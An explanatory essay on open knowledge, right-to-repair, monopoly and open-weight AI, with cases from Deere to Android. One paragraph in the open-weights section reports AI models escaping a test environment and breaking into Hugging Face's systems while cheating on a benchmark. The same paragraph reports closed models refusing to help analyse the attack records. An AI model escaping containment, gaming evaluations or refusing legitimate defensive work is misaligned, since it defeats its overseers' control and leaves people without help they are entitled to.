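# Whether open technical knowledge and the right to modify technology limit concentrated power

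## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Many people hold that monopoly and domination are harder to sustain when technical knowledge is public and when people may repair, alter and copy the technology they own. Versions of this claim appear in arguments about patents, farm machinery, software, encryption and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). The claim combines several things that often occur separately in practice, as the example of a modern tractor shows.

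### A tractor that only the dealer could service

Deere & Company, which makes John Deere tractors, is the largest manufacturer of farm machinery in the United States. One of its large tractors can have more than 20 electronic control units, small computers that monitor and run particular functions. When a mechanic replaces a unit, or some of its sensors and valves, the repair isn't finished until someone loads software from Deere onto the unit. This requires a program called Service ADVISOR, and from about 1999 Deere supplied the full version only to its authorised dealers.

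The US competition authority, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sued Deere over this arrangement in January 2025. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025), nobody outside Deere had the information to write an equivalent program, so the dealers had 100% of the market for repairs that needed one. Deere (2025) acknowledged supplying one version to dealers and another to customers, but denied breaking any law. They settled in July 2026. Under the proposed order, as the FTC describes it, Deere must for ten years offer farmers and independent mechanics the same repair resources as its dealers get. Ferguson (2026), the FTC's chairman, said Deere must supply them by the end of 2026.

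Knowing how the machine works is one part of the problem. Farmers have long fixed their own equipment, and many know its mechanics well, but they lacked knowledge of the electronics, including what a fault code meant and who could clear it. The FTC cites a count of 2,958 codes, across 14 families of equipment, that only a dealer could resolve. Of these, 185 came with a message telling the owner to call a dealer.

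Law and contract determine whether owners may modify their machines. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), in which Deere neither admits nor denies the allegations, gives owners access to what they need to return equipment to working order "in accordance with factory specifications". The order does not guarantee such access to a farmer who wants the engine to run differently from the way Deere designed it, and a licence to the tools need not include any of Deere's intellectual property.

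Changing a tractor's software takes tools as well as permission, and even the dealers lacked the necessary tools. Their version of Service ADVISOR installs files that Deere sends, but it does not let technicians alter those files or read the source code, the human-readable instructions behind them. The dealers could therefore restore a tractor but not make its software do anything new.

Building a rival tractor is even harder. Even if Deere published all its code, a newcomer would still need factories, regulatory approval, a reputation, and a sales network to compete with Deere's 1,557 dealer locations in the US and Canada. Economists call these complementary assets, meaning what someone needs besides knowledge of an invention to profit from it. The newcomer would also have to persuade farmers to switch brands, which can mean spending hundreds of thousands of dollars per machine, learning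 new controls, and losing the data their old equipment produced.

### Open knowledge, modifiability and literacy

Open technical knowledge is knowledge that anyone may obtain and use about how a technology works and how to make it. Codified knowledge is whatever someone has written down, as drawings, manuals, formulas or code. A firm can codify a great deal without publishing any of it. Deere, for example, had a database of solutions to common faults that dealers could search but farmers could not. Published knowledge is codified knowledge that outsiders can obtain. It may still not be open, since a patent publishes an invention but forbids others to use it for some years. Tacit knowledge is what people know or can do but have not written down, and they take it with them when they move. Many of the independent mechanics who work on Deere equipment, for example, are former dealer technicians.

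User modifiability is users' legal right and practical ability to inspect, repair, alter or replace parts of the technology they use. It depends on law, technical access, skill, money and equipment, and lacking any one of these can make the others useless. If the FTC is right, price had this effect on Deere's customers. The limited version of Deere's repair program available to farmers cost $3,160 for the first year, and a Deere employee expected that price to be "cost prohibitive for nearly all customers".

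Technical literacy is enough understanding of a technology to judge, repair or change it, or to choose someone who can. The definition includes choosing someone because owners can hire help. A farmer who cannot clear a fault code but knows a competent mechanic nearby has an alternative to the dealer. According to the FTC, that alternative used to benefit even farmers who stayed with the dealers, because the dealers had to compete.

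### Three kinds of power

Concentrated technological power is the ability of a few firms or states to set terms for others because they control a technology. It comes in at least three kinds, and evidence about one kind is only weak evidence about the others.

A firm has market power when it can charge more than competition would allow or keep rivals out. The FTC alleges that Deere does both in the repair market. It also says that when Deere raises the price of large machines, its two largest competitors generally raise theirs too.

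Control over users is power over what people may do with a product once they have it. A firm with many competitors can have this control if it locks the software in the products it sells. A monopoly does not always provide it, since a sole supplier of salt cannot decide what its customers cook.

Political and military power is the ability to shape laws, watch people or coerce them. Deere's lobbying against state repair bills, which the FTC describes, is a mild use of it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described an extreme use in July 2026, when he wrote that his main fear is of authoritarian governments using superior AI to gain a permanent military advantage or repress their own people. He added that this danger does not depend on whether those governments' models are open, since the worst model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives to its army.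 A country could have many competing AI firms and low prices and still face this danger.

### Four ways openness could check power

A check is anything that makes the abuse of power reversible or harmful to the person or organisation that holds it. Openness could provide a check in four ways, all of which appear in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that the chipmaker and 24 other companies and organisations signed in defence of AI models that anyone can download. The signatories have a stake in such models (Nvidia sells the chips they run on), but the reasoning also applies to other technologies, such as tractors.

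The most familiar idea is that open technical knowledge helps rivals enter a market. A newcomer who can read how a product works doesn't have to repeat all the research behind it, and so can undercut an incumbent that charges too much. This affects market power, but only to the extent that the newcomer can get the complementary assets. It may also work at one level of an industry and fail at another. In *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of a 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) judged that downloadable models would probably change little among the developers of the most advanced AI, where who can take part depends on computing power. It expected them to have more effect on the market for applications that use those models.

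Users can also leave a supplier. Someone who has a working copy of a program and the right to alter it can refuse the supplier's next set of terms, and a group of such users can start a fork, an independent version that begins from a copy of the code. Leaving directly loosens the supplier's control over users. The possibility of leaving also restrains prices, often without anyone going. Both effects depend on leaving being inexpensive, which it is not for the owner of a large tractor.

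Inspection by outsiders works by exposing abuse. A researcher who can see inside a product may find a hidden function or a fault that its maker missed or concealed. Such findings can help limit control over users and, when a government uses the product, political power. But exposure achieves little unless a court, a newspaper or a group of customers acts on what the inspectors find.

Lastly, openness may limit power by giving others a comparable capability, the route that bears most directly on force. A state that alone has a weapon can threaten others freely, but its threats are less effective if they have the weapon too or can defend themselves. The Nvidia letter's signatories argue this for computer security, where defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Amodei answers that defence does not always keep up. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus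 into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while protecting a population takes years. Much also depends on what people receive, so Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain network, distinguishes spreading the use of a technology from spreading control over it.

### Degrees of access to an AI model

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mostly of weights, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer trains the model by running it on huge quantities of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights. This takes compute, the computing power used to train and run models. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once the weights exist, copying them costs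 very little by comparison, so it matters a good deal who is allowed to have a copy.

Bengio and colleagues set out a scale that starts with models a company keeps to itself and continues through the degrees of access below. The fully open example, OLMo, comes from *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

| Degree of access | What the user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Use the model through a website or app | Midjourney v7 |
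| Programming interface (API), usually paid | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Also have the model trained further on the user's own data | GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download the model, run it on any suitable machine, alter it | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study and repeat the training, within limits set by the licence | BLOOM |
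| Full open source | Use, study, rebuild, alter and share it for any purpose | OLMo |

The largest step is the release of the weights. Without them, users have only a closed model, which *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines as a hidden procedure that takes in text and returns text, and that may involve several models and other processing. The company that runs the procedure can change the service, raise its price or withdraw it. With the weights, a user can compute the full range of probabilities from which the model draws its output, keep sensitive data on a private machine, and retrain the model. The developer cannot take the weights back, since anyone may have kept a copy. That permanence appeals to users who fear dependence on a supplier, but it alarms people who fear misuse, because the access that lets a hospital adapt a model to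 medical notes also lets someone else remove its safeguards.

Releasing a model's weights does not by itself make it open source. The company may withhold the training data and code. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that others can then repurpose the model but cannot reproduce it from scratch. The licence may also impose conditions, as Meta's does for its Llama models.

People disagree about how much a developer must release to call an AI system "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has also issued one for AI. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) summarises it as requiring developers to release weights, code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it, under open source licences. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* reserves "fully open source" for releases that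 include the data itself. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people interested in running models themselves, describes members who judge a model's openness by the freedom it gives them, whatever the licence says.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It blurs the line between closed and open models because a student can gain abilities from a closed model without access to its weights. Amodei says distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. The Nvidia letter's signatories call it a widely used technique and want the law to deal only with unlawful extraction. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it.

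### Three positions and the facts that divide them

Defenders of openness hold that public knowledge and the right to modify technology limit concentrated power, because they let rivals enter a market, users leave a product, outsiders inspect the technology and others keep pace with the leaders. Sceptics reply that openness mostly shifts power to the owners of whatever stays scarce, such as factories, networks or compute. A third view, about AI only, is that the most capable models should not be open to all, because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can recall the model after release.

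The positions overlap more than they appear to in public debate. The NTIA warned that downloadable models could create an impression of competition while a few firms still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff, but it also expected these models to help smaller companies. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for safety before release.

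CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that people who face uncertainty about open models tend to lean on whichever issue they already put first. Much of the disagreement is nonetheless about facts:

- When technical knowledge spreads, do leading firms lose their position, or do they keep it through complementary assets?
- Where users may repair, modify and copy, do enough of them do so to weaken a dominant firm?
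- How many people need technical skill before everyone else benefits from it, and can AI stand in for skill that people lack?
- Has wide knowledge of weapons and encryption restrained states and armies?
- How long is the lag, and can a model that trails the leaders by some months still serve as a check?
- What can someone do who has a model's weights but little compute?
- When many people hold a comparable capability, does that favour those who defend or those who attack?

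## The case that shared knowledge and the right to modify limit monopoly

Not all defences of open technology concern monopoly in the economist's sense. One of the older arguments, from 1973, is about dependence on a kind of product, whoever makes it. Later writers focused on programs that users can't change, computers that outsiders can't build on, and firms that shut out compatible products. Vitalik Buterin's December 2025 account of why large organisations gain an advantage over smaller ones connects many of these concerns. In July 2026, a group of technology companies applied a version of the argument for openness to AI.

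### Tools that serve their users' purposes

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich called a tool convivial if anyone can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they have chosen. Nobody needs a certificate to use such a tool, and one person's use doesn't interfere with another's. Even a complicated tool can be convivial. The telephone is, despite the engineering and central administration behind it, because callers decide whom to call and what to say. A simple tool can fail to be convivial if an institution restricts it, as when the law allows only licence holders to use a dentist's drill. Illich put cars that can't be repaired with pliers and screwdrivers in the same class.

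Illich distinguished ordinary monopoly, in which one company controls a market, from "radical monopoly", in which one type of product crowds out every other way of meeting a need. A company that drove out rival soft drinks would still leave people free to drink water. Cars in Los Angeles, by contrast, had practically ruled out walking and cycling. For Illich, it made no difference how many drivers chose Fords over Chevrolets, so more competition between car makers could not solve the problem.

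Illich also connected independence with understanding. He wrote that where convivial tools prevail, people can fully understand what a goldsmith does without having the goldsmith's skill. He feared that specialised tools destroy this shared understanding and that the law then makes the loss permanent. In Latin American cities, for example, people built their own houses and could have built better ones from cheap parts designed for self-assembly. But governments refused permits to anyone without a plan signed by an architect, so people lost both the house and what they would have learned by building it.

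Illich's remedy was for societies to set political limits on their tools, which goes well beyond publishing designs. He thought a motorway network was harmful regardless of who owned it, and that safer, more durable cars would only deepen people's dependence on cars. Presumably he would have said the same of cars that are easier to repair. He argued from illustrations, not measurements, and he offers little to someone who complains that one firm charges too much. His narrower contribution to the case against monopoly is that people who understand their tools and can adapt them need their suppliers less.

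### Free software and copyleft

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement in 1983, makes a related argument about computer programs. In 1984 the movement began the GNU Project to build a free operating system, where "free" refers to liberty, not price. The project's *What is Free Software?* defines a program as free if its users may run it for any purpose (freedom 0), study and change it (freedom 1), pass on copies (freedom 2) and pass on their modified versions (freedom 3).

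Stallman explains in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* that the first two of these freedoms give each user control over a program, and the other two let any group of users control it together. Collective control matters because most people can't program, but they can still run a version that someone else has repaired.

Kuhn and Stallman argue in *Freedom or Power?* that proprietary software does harm even where there is no monopoly, because the developer still has power over users and "a choice of masters is not freedom". This is mainly a moral claim, but part of it is factual. If only the developer can change a program, the developer will be tempted to mistreat its users, who may never find out without the source code. Stallman gives the example of Amazon's Kindle reader, which has a back door that can erase books.

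If an author puts a program in the public domain, a company can improve it and sell the result as a closed product, whose users don't get these freedoms. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* describes a legal way to prevent this. The author keeps the copyright but grants everyone the right to use, change and redistribute the program, on condition that anyone who passes on a version, altered or not, passes on the same rights. Copyright law then stops people who redistribute the program from adding restrictions.

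Copyleft also affects what firms do with improvements. A programmer may want to publish her changes while her employer wants to sell them. The GNU Project says that when the employer learns it can distribute the improved version only as free software, it usually releases it rather than throw it away. The project credits copyleft for the existence of its C++ compiler. This is a participant's account, but it is clear enough how the licence works. A leader that uses its followers' work must make its improvements available to them.

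Stallman and his colleagues acknowledge two ways a company can get around the right to modify software. It can publish a device's code but build the device to reject altered versions, which the GNU Project says makes the freedom to change the program an empty pretence. It can also keep the program on its own servers. Someone who sends text to an online translation service, for example, never receives a copy of the software and so cannot change it. The Affero GPL, a stricter licence, requires anyone who offers the public a service based on a modified program to release the modified source, but it gives users no control over the company's servers.

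### Technology that outsiders can build on

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain asks something more practical: can strangers add to a technology without anyone's permission? Zittrain (2008), in *The Generative Pattern*, calls a system generative when a broad and varied public can contribute to it unfiltered and so change it in ways its makers did not foresee. He names five things that make it so:

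- how much effort the technology saves
- how many uses people can adapt it to
- how easy it is to master
- how easily people can get hold of it and of the knowledge they need
- how readily one person's changes pass to others

Much of the argument about power depends on how easily people can share their modifications. A program that one person writes can reach tens of millions of machines in moments. A new gadget built from an electronics kit spreads more slowly because every other owner of the kit must wire it by hand. When modifications are easy to share, a few skilled people can give everyone else an alternative to a monopoly's product.

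Zittrain thinks shared knowledge and the right to modify technology are how newcomers beat established firms. The disruptive technologies of the personal computer era came from what Zittrain (2009) called "obscure backwaters" in *The End of the Generative Internet*, while incumbents backed closed networks such as CompuServe and AOL. Personal computers running ordinary software also replaced dedicated word-processing machines.

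Zittrain disagrees with Stallman about what has to be open. Windows is proprietary, but anyone can write programs for it, so Zittrain counts it as generative. The TiVo video recorder runs on Linux, which is free software, but its maker designed it to run only approved code, so he doesn't count it. Windows also complicates the argument that openness limits monopoly, since Microsoft welcomed outside programmers and still dominated operating systems. Figures that Zittrain (2006) cites in *The Generative Internet* also suggest that easy entry didn't stop a few firms from taking most of the revenue. Of 23,311 American software companies in 2004, more than half had two to four employees, yet the 0.2% of producers with over 5,000 employees took about two-thirds of the industry's revenue.

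Zittrain also feared that openness would scare users into preferring locked devices, because a computer that runs any stranger's program will also run malicious ones. To prevent this, he suggested machines with a safe mode for trusted programs and an experimental mode for everything else.

### Compatibility without permission

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and activist, argues in his writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that companies that dominated technology markets were once replaced quickly because of adversarial interoperability. This means making a product work with another company's product without that company's permission, as some makers of third-party printer ink do.

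People often stay with a dominant product because everyone they deal with uses it, or because their files and equipment depend on it. A newcomer whose product works with the old one doesn't have to persuade them to give all that up. In Doctorow's account, Microsoft came close to controlling office networks through a proprietary protocol called SMB, until a doctoral student released Samba, a free program that let Macs and other machines join the same networks. Similarly, Phoenix and Compaq cloned the proprietary chips in IBM's early personal computers, which opened the market to compatible machines.

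Doctorow says the firms that grew up this way have since used software patents, copyright claims and digital locks to stop others from doing the same. According to EFF's summary in *How to Fix the Internet*, he wants to change contract law and two US statutes, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so that they support compatible products. His historical claim rests on an advocate's list of successes, which can't show how often the method failed or what else brought the incumbents down.

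On his blog, Pluralistic, Cory Doctorow concedes that a legal right to repair may come too late. He describes car makers moving diagnostic data onto wireless networks that independent garages can't lawfully tap. If that barrier lasts long enough, mechanics change careers and investors avoid parts manufacturing, leaving few people to use the right.

### Buterin on scale and diffusion

In *Balance of power* (December 2025), Buterin explains why governments as well as firms might need a check. He argues that, because of economies of scale, an organisation with twice the resources of a rival can often make more than twice the progress, so its lead grows, which helps it grow further. Without a check, this process would end with one organisation far ahead of all the others.

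Buterin says two forces historically limited the concentration of power. The first was that distance, slow communication and internal conflict made big organisations and empires inefficient. The second was diffusion, the spread of knowledge and capability from leaders to followers. Workers changed employers and took their skills with them, countries learned from their trading partners, and anyone who bought a product could take it apart to see how it worked.

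He thinks both forces have weakened. Automation lets a few people run operations that once needed thousands, which removes much of the difficulty of operating at a large scale, and faster technical progress increases the rewards of scale. Companies can also now sell a device, or access to a program on their servers, in a form that customers can use but can't inspect or alter. This lets use of the technology spread around the world while the maker keeps control of it.

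A small calculation shows why the rate of diffusion matters so much. Suppose that scale turns a twofold lead into a 2.02-fold lead in one year. It is convenient to work with the natural logarithm of the lead, which is zero when the two sides are equal. The logarithm rises from 0.693 to 0.703, or by about 1.4%. If it keeps growing at that rate, and diffusion removes a fraction *d* of it each year, then:

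log lead next year = log lead this year × 1.0144 × (1 − *d*)

| Share of the log lead removed each year | Lead after 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2-fold | 2.7-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 1% | 2.1-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 3% | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |

Diffusion of about 1.4% a year would keep the lead at twofold. More diffusion would close the gap, and less would let it widen without limit, so a modest change in either diffusion or the effect of scale can reverse the long-run result. At 3% diffusion, the follower catches up only while scale turns a twofold lead into less than about 2.04-fold in a year. This helps explain why Buterin worries about products that look harmless individually. If each slightly reduces what outsiders can learn, together they could slow diffusion enough for the gap to widen.

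These rates are assumed, not measured, and the model leaves out a lot. It treats diffusion as steady, although a patent ruling or an export ban can change it suddenly. It also ignores complementary assets, which may not spread the way knowledge does, and the chance that a newcomer overtakes both sides with a different technology. Leaders who expect followers to copy everything may invest less, in which case the gap would close partly because the leaders slowed down. The size of a lead also doesn't determine how much power it gives, since a 1.4-fold advantage might matter little between software firms and a great deal between armies.

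Buterin's remedies aim to speed up diffusion. The existing ones he cites include copyleft, technical standards such as the European Union's requirement for USB-C charging ports, and bans on the non-compete agreements that stop employees from taking their knowledge to a rival. He also endorses Doctorow's adversarial interoperability. His most novel proposal, modelled on the EU's carbon charge on imports, is to tax products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax for a company that shares its technology. Someone would have to measure how proprietary a product is, and companies would have an incentive to dispute the result. Buterin accepts that spreading capability can put dangerous tools in more hands, so he wants defensive technologies to spread with it.

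### The companies' case for open weights

Nvidia and its co-signatories apply this reasoning to AI in their letter of 24 July 2026. They issued it a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that officials in Washington had responded to the model by raising the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to head off US restrictions on open weights. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

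When many organisations can adapt and run the same model, the signatories expect competition to increase and prices to fall, both among the companies that train models and among suppliers of chips, cloud computing and applications. A business could use a cheap specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when a task needed one.

They say organisations want control over the AI they use so they can avoid being locked into one provider or losing what they have built up while using it. With that control, a hospital, for example, would not lose two years of work adapting a model if the provider withdrew it.

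The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Someone can breach a closed model, or it can go wrong in ways outsiders can't detect, and the damage spreads if much of the economy depends on it. An incident that same month lends this some support. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios reports in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, the commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models it could run itself. This case shows that a provider's rules can prevent a customer from using a model when they need it, but it is weaker evidence of how the risks compare overall. The signatories also acknowledge that modified versions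 of an open model are hard to trace or reverse.

The letter's signatories support their case with the history of open-source software, but they ask for less than Stallman does. They defend the release of weights without calling on developers to publish the rest. They also ask the government to widen access to compute for startups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. Those requests suggest they don't expect weights alone to produce many competing developers.

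Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Axios observes that companies selling chips and other infrastructure gain from every additional model that needs their products, and the same presumably holds for cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. If models become cheap and interchangeable, profits may shift from the firms that sell access to models to the firms that supply the machines. Not every signatory fits this pattern, since Google and OpenAI signed although most of their models are closed. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign and published its own position three days later. The letter's arguments may still be right, but the signatories' interests are a reason to check whether open weights would reduce concentration across the whole industry or only in the part where most signatories don't make their money.

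### The argument as premises

No single author above holds all of the following, but together they make the strongest version of the case.

1. Leaders in a technology tend to extend their lead unless something counteracts the advantages of scale.
2. Open technical knowledge reaches followers fast enough to hold that lead steady or shrink it.
3. Followers can obtain the complementary assets they need to turn knowledge into rival products.
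4. Where users have the legal right and the practical means to repair, modify and copy, enough of them do so, or could credibly do so, to restrain the supplier.
5. Changes made by a skilled minority reach everyone else cheaply, so most people don't need technical skill themselves.
6. Firms can now spread the use of a product without spreading control over it, so diffusion needs help from law or licences.
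7. When many people can inspect a technology and hold comparable capabilities, they restrain powerful firms and states more than they help attackers.
8. In AI, open-weight models stay close enough to the frontier, and are usable enough without vast compute, for the earlier premises to apply.

The conclusion about market power depends heavily on premise 3. Premises 4 and 5 could be enough to limit control over users even if the leading firm kept its market share. The conclusion about political and military power depends mostly on premise 7, which has the least evidence from the history of software.

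## The case that control moves to whatever stays scarce

Sceptics of openness mostly criticise premise 3, that followers can obtain what they need to turn knowledge into rival products. They accept that knowledge spreads, and many want it to spread further, but they argue that making knowledge free strengthens whoever owns the complementary assets needed to turn it into products. The economist David Teece made this argument in a 1986 paper about why inventors so often fail to profit from good inventions.

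### How EMI lost the CAT scanner

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revised version of that paper, begins with the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. The British company EMI invented it and began selling it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. Competitors could take the machine apart and copy its essential features. Two of them, General Electric and Technicare, already had experienced sales staff, service operations and a reputation among hospitals. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead to Technicare, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. In 1979 EMI engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced the company to accept a takeover.

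In Teece's account, an inventor loses out like this when the invention is easy to copy and selling it takes complementary assets that are hard to get. Ease of copying depends on the law and on the product. Coca-Cola can keep its syrup formula secret, but nobody can stop rivals from using a published mathematical method. Complementary assets matter most once an industry has settled on a standard design. Firms compete mainly on design until then and on price afterwards, which favours those with large factories and established distribution.

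Some of these assets are easy to obtain. A company that wants to make running shoes can use general-purpose equipment for everything except the moulds for the soles. In such cases, knowledge may be all a newcomer lacks, and copying can end a leader's dominance. Teece gives the example of Dow Chemical's rigid polyurethane foam, which many small firms with lower costs quickly copied in the 1960s. Specialised assets are riskier to obtain, because a firm must spend heavily on something that is worth little if the product fails. In the extreme case, where established firms completely monopolise a specialised asset and the invention is easy to copy, Teece thinks they could take all the profit.

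Teece also argues that weak legal protection gives firms more reason to own the scarce assets themselves. Patents did not stop rivals of American drug companies from selling close substitutes, sometimes made by changing a single molecule. So after the 1940s, the companies stopped licensing their drugs to other manufacturers and built sales forces to visit doctors, whose prescriptions decided what patients bought. If Teece is right, making knowledge public can encourage large, integrated firms.

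Teece chose his cases to illustrate his theory, so they don't show how often control moves in this way. He also wrote about who profits, which is not always who has power. EMI's loss did not hurt hospitals, which could choose among several scanner suppliers.

### Giving away what sells alongside

If the owner of a scarce asset gains when its complements (the things people use with it) become cheap, the owner has a reason to make them cheap. Business strategists call this commoditising the complement.

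Suppose a device needs two parts, A and B, each with a single seller, and neither part costs anything to reproduce. There are 90 possible buyers, and one drops out for each dollar added to the combined price. If each seller sets the price that earns it the most, given what the other charges, both charge $30. If anyone may copy B, its price falls to zero, and the seller of A earns the most by charging $45.

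| What others may copy | Price of the pair | Buyers | Profit of A's seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | $60 | 30 | $900 |
| B only | $45 | 45 | $2,025 |
| Both parts | $0 | 90 | $0 |

When B becomes free, the seller of A more than doubles its profit, so it would pay up to $1,125 to develop a version of B and give it away. Buyers gain too, since they pay a quarter less and more of them can afford the device. They would gain far more if A were also open, but A's seller will resist that as strongly as it promotes opening B. The example leaves out the cost of inventing either part and assumes A's seller can't use its position to dictate who makes B.

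This strategy can explain why companies give away code or AI models without assuming that they act on principle, and it fits the interests of the chip and cloud companies that signed Nvidia's letter. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) suggest that the best hope for open-source AI may be a "rogue" technology giant that uses openness against other giants. Such openness lasts only as long as it is profitable, and a company that has released one model's weights can still keep its next model closed.

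### The IBM PC

IBM gave its designers one year to develop its personal computer, which it launched in 1981. They bought standard parts from outside suppliers, including a processor from Intel, and had Microsoft supply the operating system, DOS. IBM wrote the BIOS itself. This software, stored on a chip, prepares the machine's components at start-up and loads the operating system.

IBM also made it easy for others to add to the machine. According to Hackaday's *Clone Wars* (2026), the company expected little of the PC and did nothing to protect its bus, the connections into which owners plug extra circuit cards. Teece gives IBM more credit for strategy. He says that by publishing technical information, it persuaded other firms to supply programs and accessories it would otherwise have had to develop. IBM estimated that at least 3,000 such products were on sale by mid-1983.

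Anyone could therefore buy most of what a compatible computer required. Microsoft could also sell DOS to other companies because IBM had not secured exclusive rights to it, according to the publisher InformIT. IBM did hold the copyright on the remaining part, the BIOS. Columbia Data Products, which built the first clone, got around the copyright through clean-room design. In this method, one group of engineers studies the original program and describes what it does. Another group, who have never seen the code, writes a new program from that description. The new program does the same job without copying IBM's text, which is all that the copyright protects.

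Communications of the ACM's *The IBM PC* (2012) describes how IBM lost control of the PC. Other manufacturers copied each new IBM model, and in 1986 the largest of them, Compaq, built a computer around Intel's latest processor before IBM did. In 1987 IBM tried to regain control. It replaced its whole range with the PS/2, which had a new, heavily patented bus, and expected rivals to pay for a licence. Analysts thought they would have to. Instead, the clone makers kept improving IBM's old design, and by 1994 IBM was no longer the largest seller of personal computers.

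For almost a decade, no single company could redefine the PC. Assembling one with a screwdriver took about an hour, and the only custom part a manufacturer needed was a badge with its name. Intel managed to redefine the PC in 1996, when it established a new standard layout for the main circuit board. By then its dominance had spread from processors to other components. People began to call the machines "Wintel" computers, after Windows and Intel.

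Microsoft and Intel had much larger market shares than any computer maker. In 1999 the court hearing the US government's antitrust case found that Microsoft had held more than 90% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs in every year of the previous decade. The European Commission put Intel's share of the processors for such machines at 70% or more between 2002 and 2007.

Teece revised his paper before most of this happened, and he counted the PC as a triumph for IBM. He thought IBM's reputation was its greatest asset and that the clones had only somewhat slowed its growth. His theory explains the later outcome better than his assessment of IBM did. Buyers were willing to do without IBM's name, but they still wanted Microsoft's operating system, which ran their programs, and an Intel-compatible processor. Copying the BIOS broke IBM's hold only because anyone could buy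 those two assets. If IBM had held exclusive rights to DOS, even a computer with a perfect copy of the BIOS would have lacked the standard operating system.

### Android

Android, the operating system on most of the world's smartphones, shows how a company can keep control of a product after publishing its code. Google bought Android's original developer in 2005, when it expected people to move from desktop computers to phones and wanted them to keep using its search engine. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018), a summary of its decision to fine Google, the company publishes the source code of each new version, and anyone may in principle modify it to create a fork. The code covers a phone's basic functions but not Google's own apps and services, such as the Play Store, from which most users get their other apps. Manufacturers must sign a contract to install Google's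 apps and services.

The Commission found that, outside China, Google had more than 95% of the market for mobile operating systems that manufacturers can license, and its Play Store accounted for more than 90% of app downloads on Android devices. The first figure excludes Apple, which doesn't license its system. With Apple included, Android ran on about 80% of smart mobile devices. The Commission judged that competition from Apple did too little to restrain Google, partly because Apple's devices usually cost more and also came with Google as the default search engine.

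It objected to three practices:

- Manufacturers that wanted the Play Store had to install Google's search app and its Chrome browser as well.
- Google paid some large manufacturers and network operators to install no rival search app on any of their Android devices.
- Manufacturers that wanted Google's apps had to promise not to sell even one device running a fork that Google had not approved.

The ban on forks matters most here because it made the right to copy the code nearly useless to an established phone maker. A company that tried a fork on one model would lose the Play Store on all the others. The Commission found evidence that the ban kept several large manufacturers from selling devices that used Fire OS, Amazon's working fork. Google said it needed the ban to stop Android from splitting into incompatible versions. The Commission answered that Google could have set technical standards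 for devices carrying its own apps without banning forks on other devices.

To show how preinstallation affects search, the Commission compared searches on two kinds of phone in 2016. On Android devices, which came with Google's search app, more than 95% of searches went through Google. On Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing, the figure was below 25%. People who bought Windows phones may have differed in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to preinstallation, but a gap this large is hard to explain by quality alone.

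The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. On appeal in 2022, the EU's General Court annulled the part of the decision about payments for exclusivity and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again and lost in July 2026. In *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the agreements against forks were liable to shrink the market for incompatible versions and so strengthen Google's dominance. Neither the Court of Justice nor the Commission objected to Android being open source.

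Google has since also tightened its control over which apps people can install. It now requires developers to register their identity, even if they distribute their apps outside the Play Store. According to Google's *Android developer verification* (2026), the requirement took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand for apps from seven stores, including Samsung's and Xiaomi's. Simons (2026) reports in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* that the requirement will start expanding worldwide in January 2027 and come to cover every source of apps over several months.

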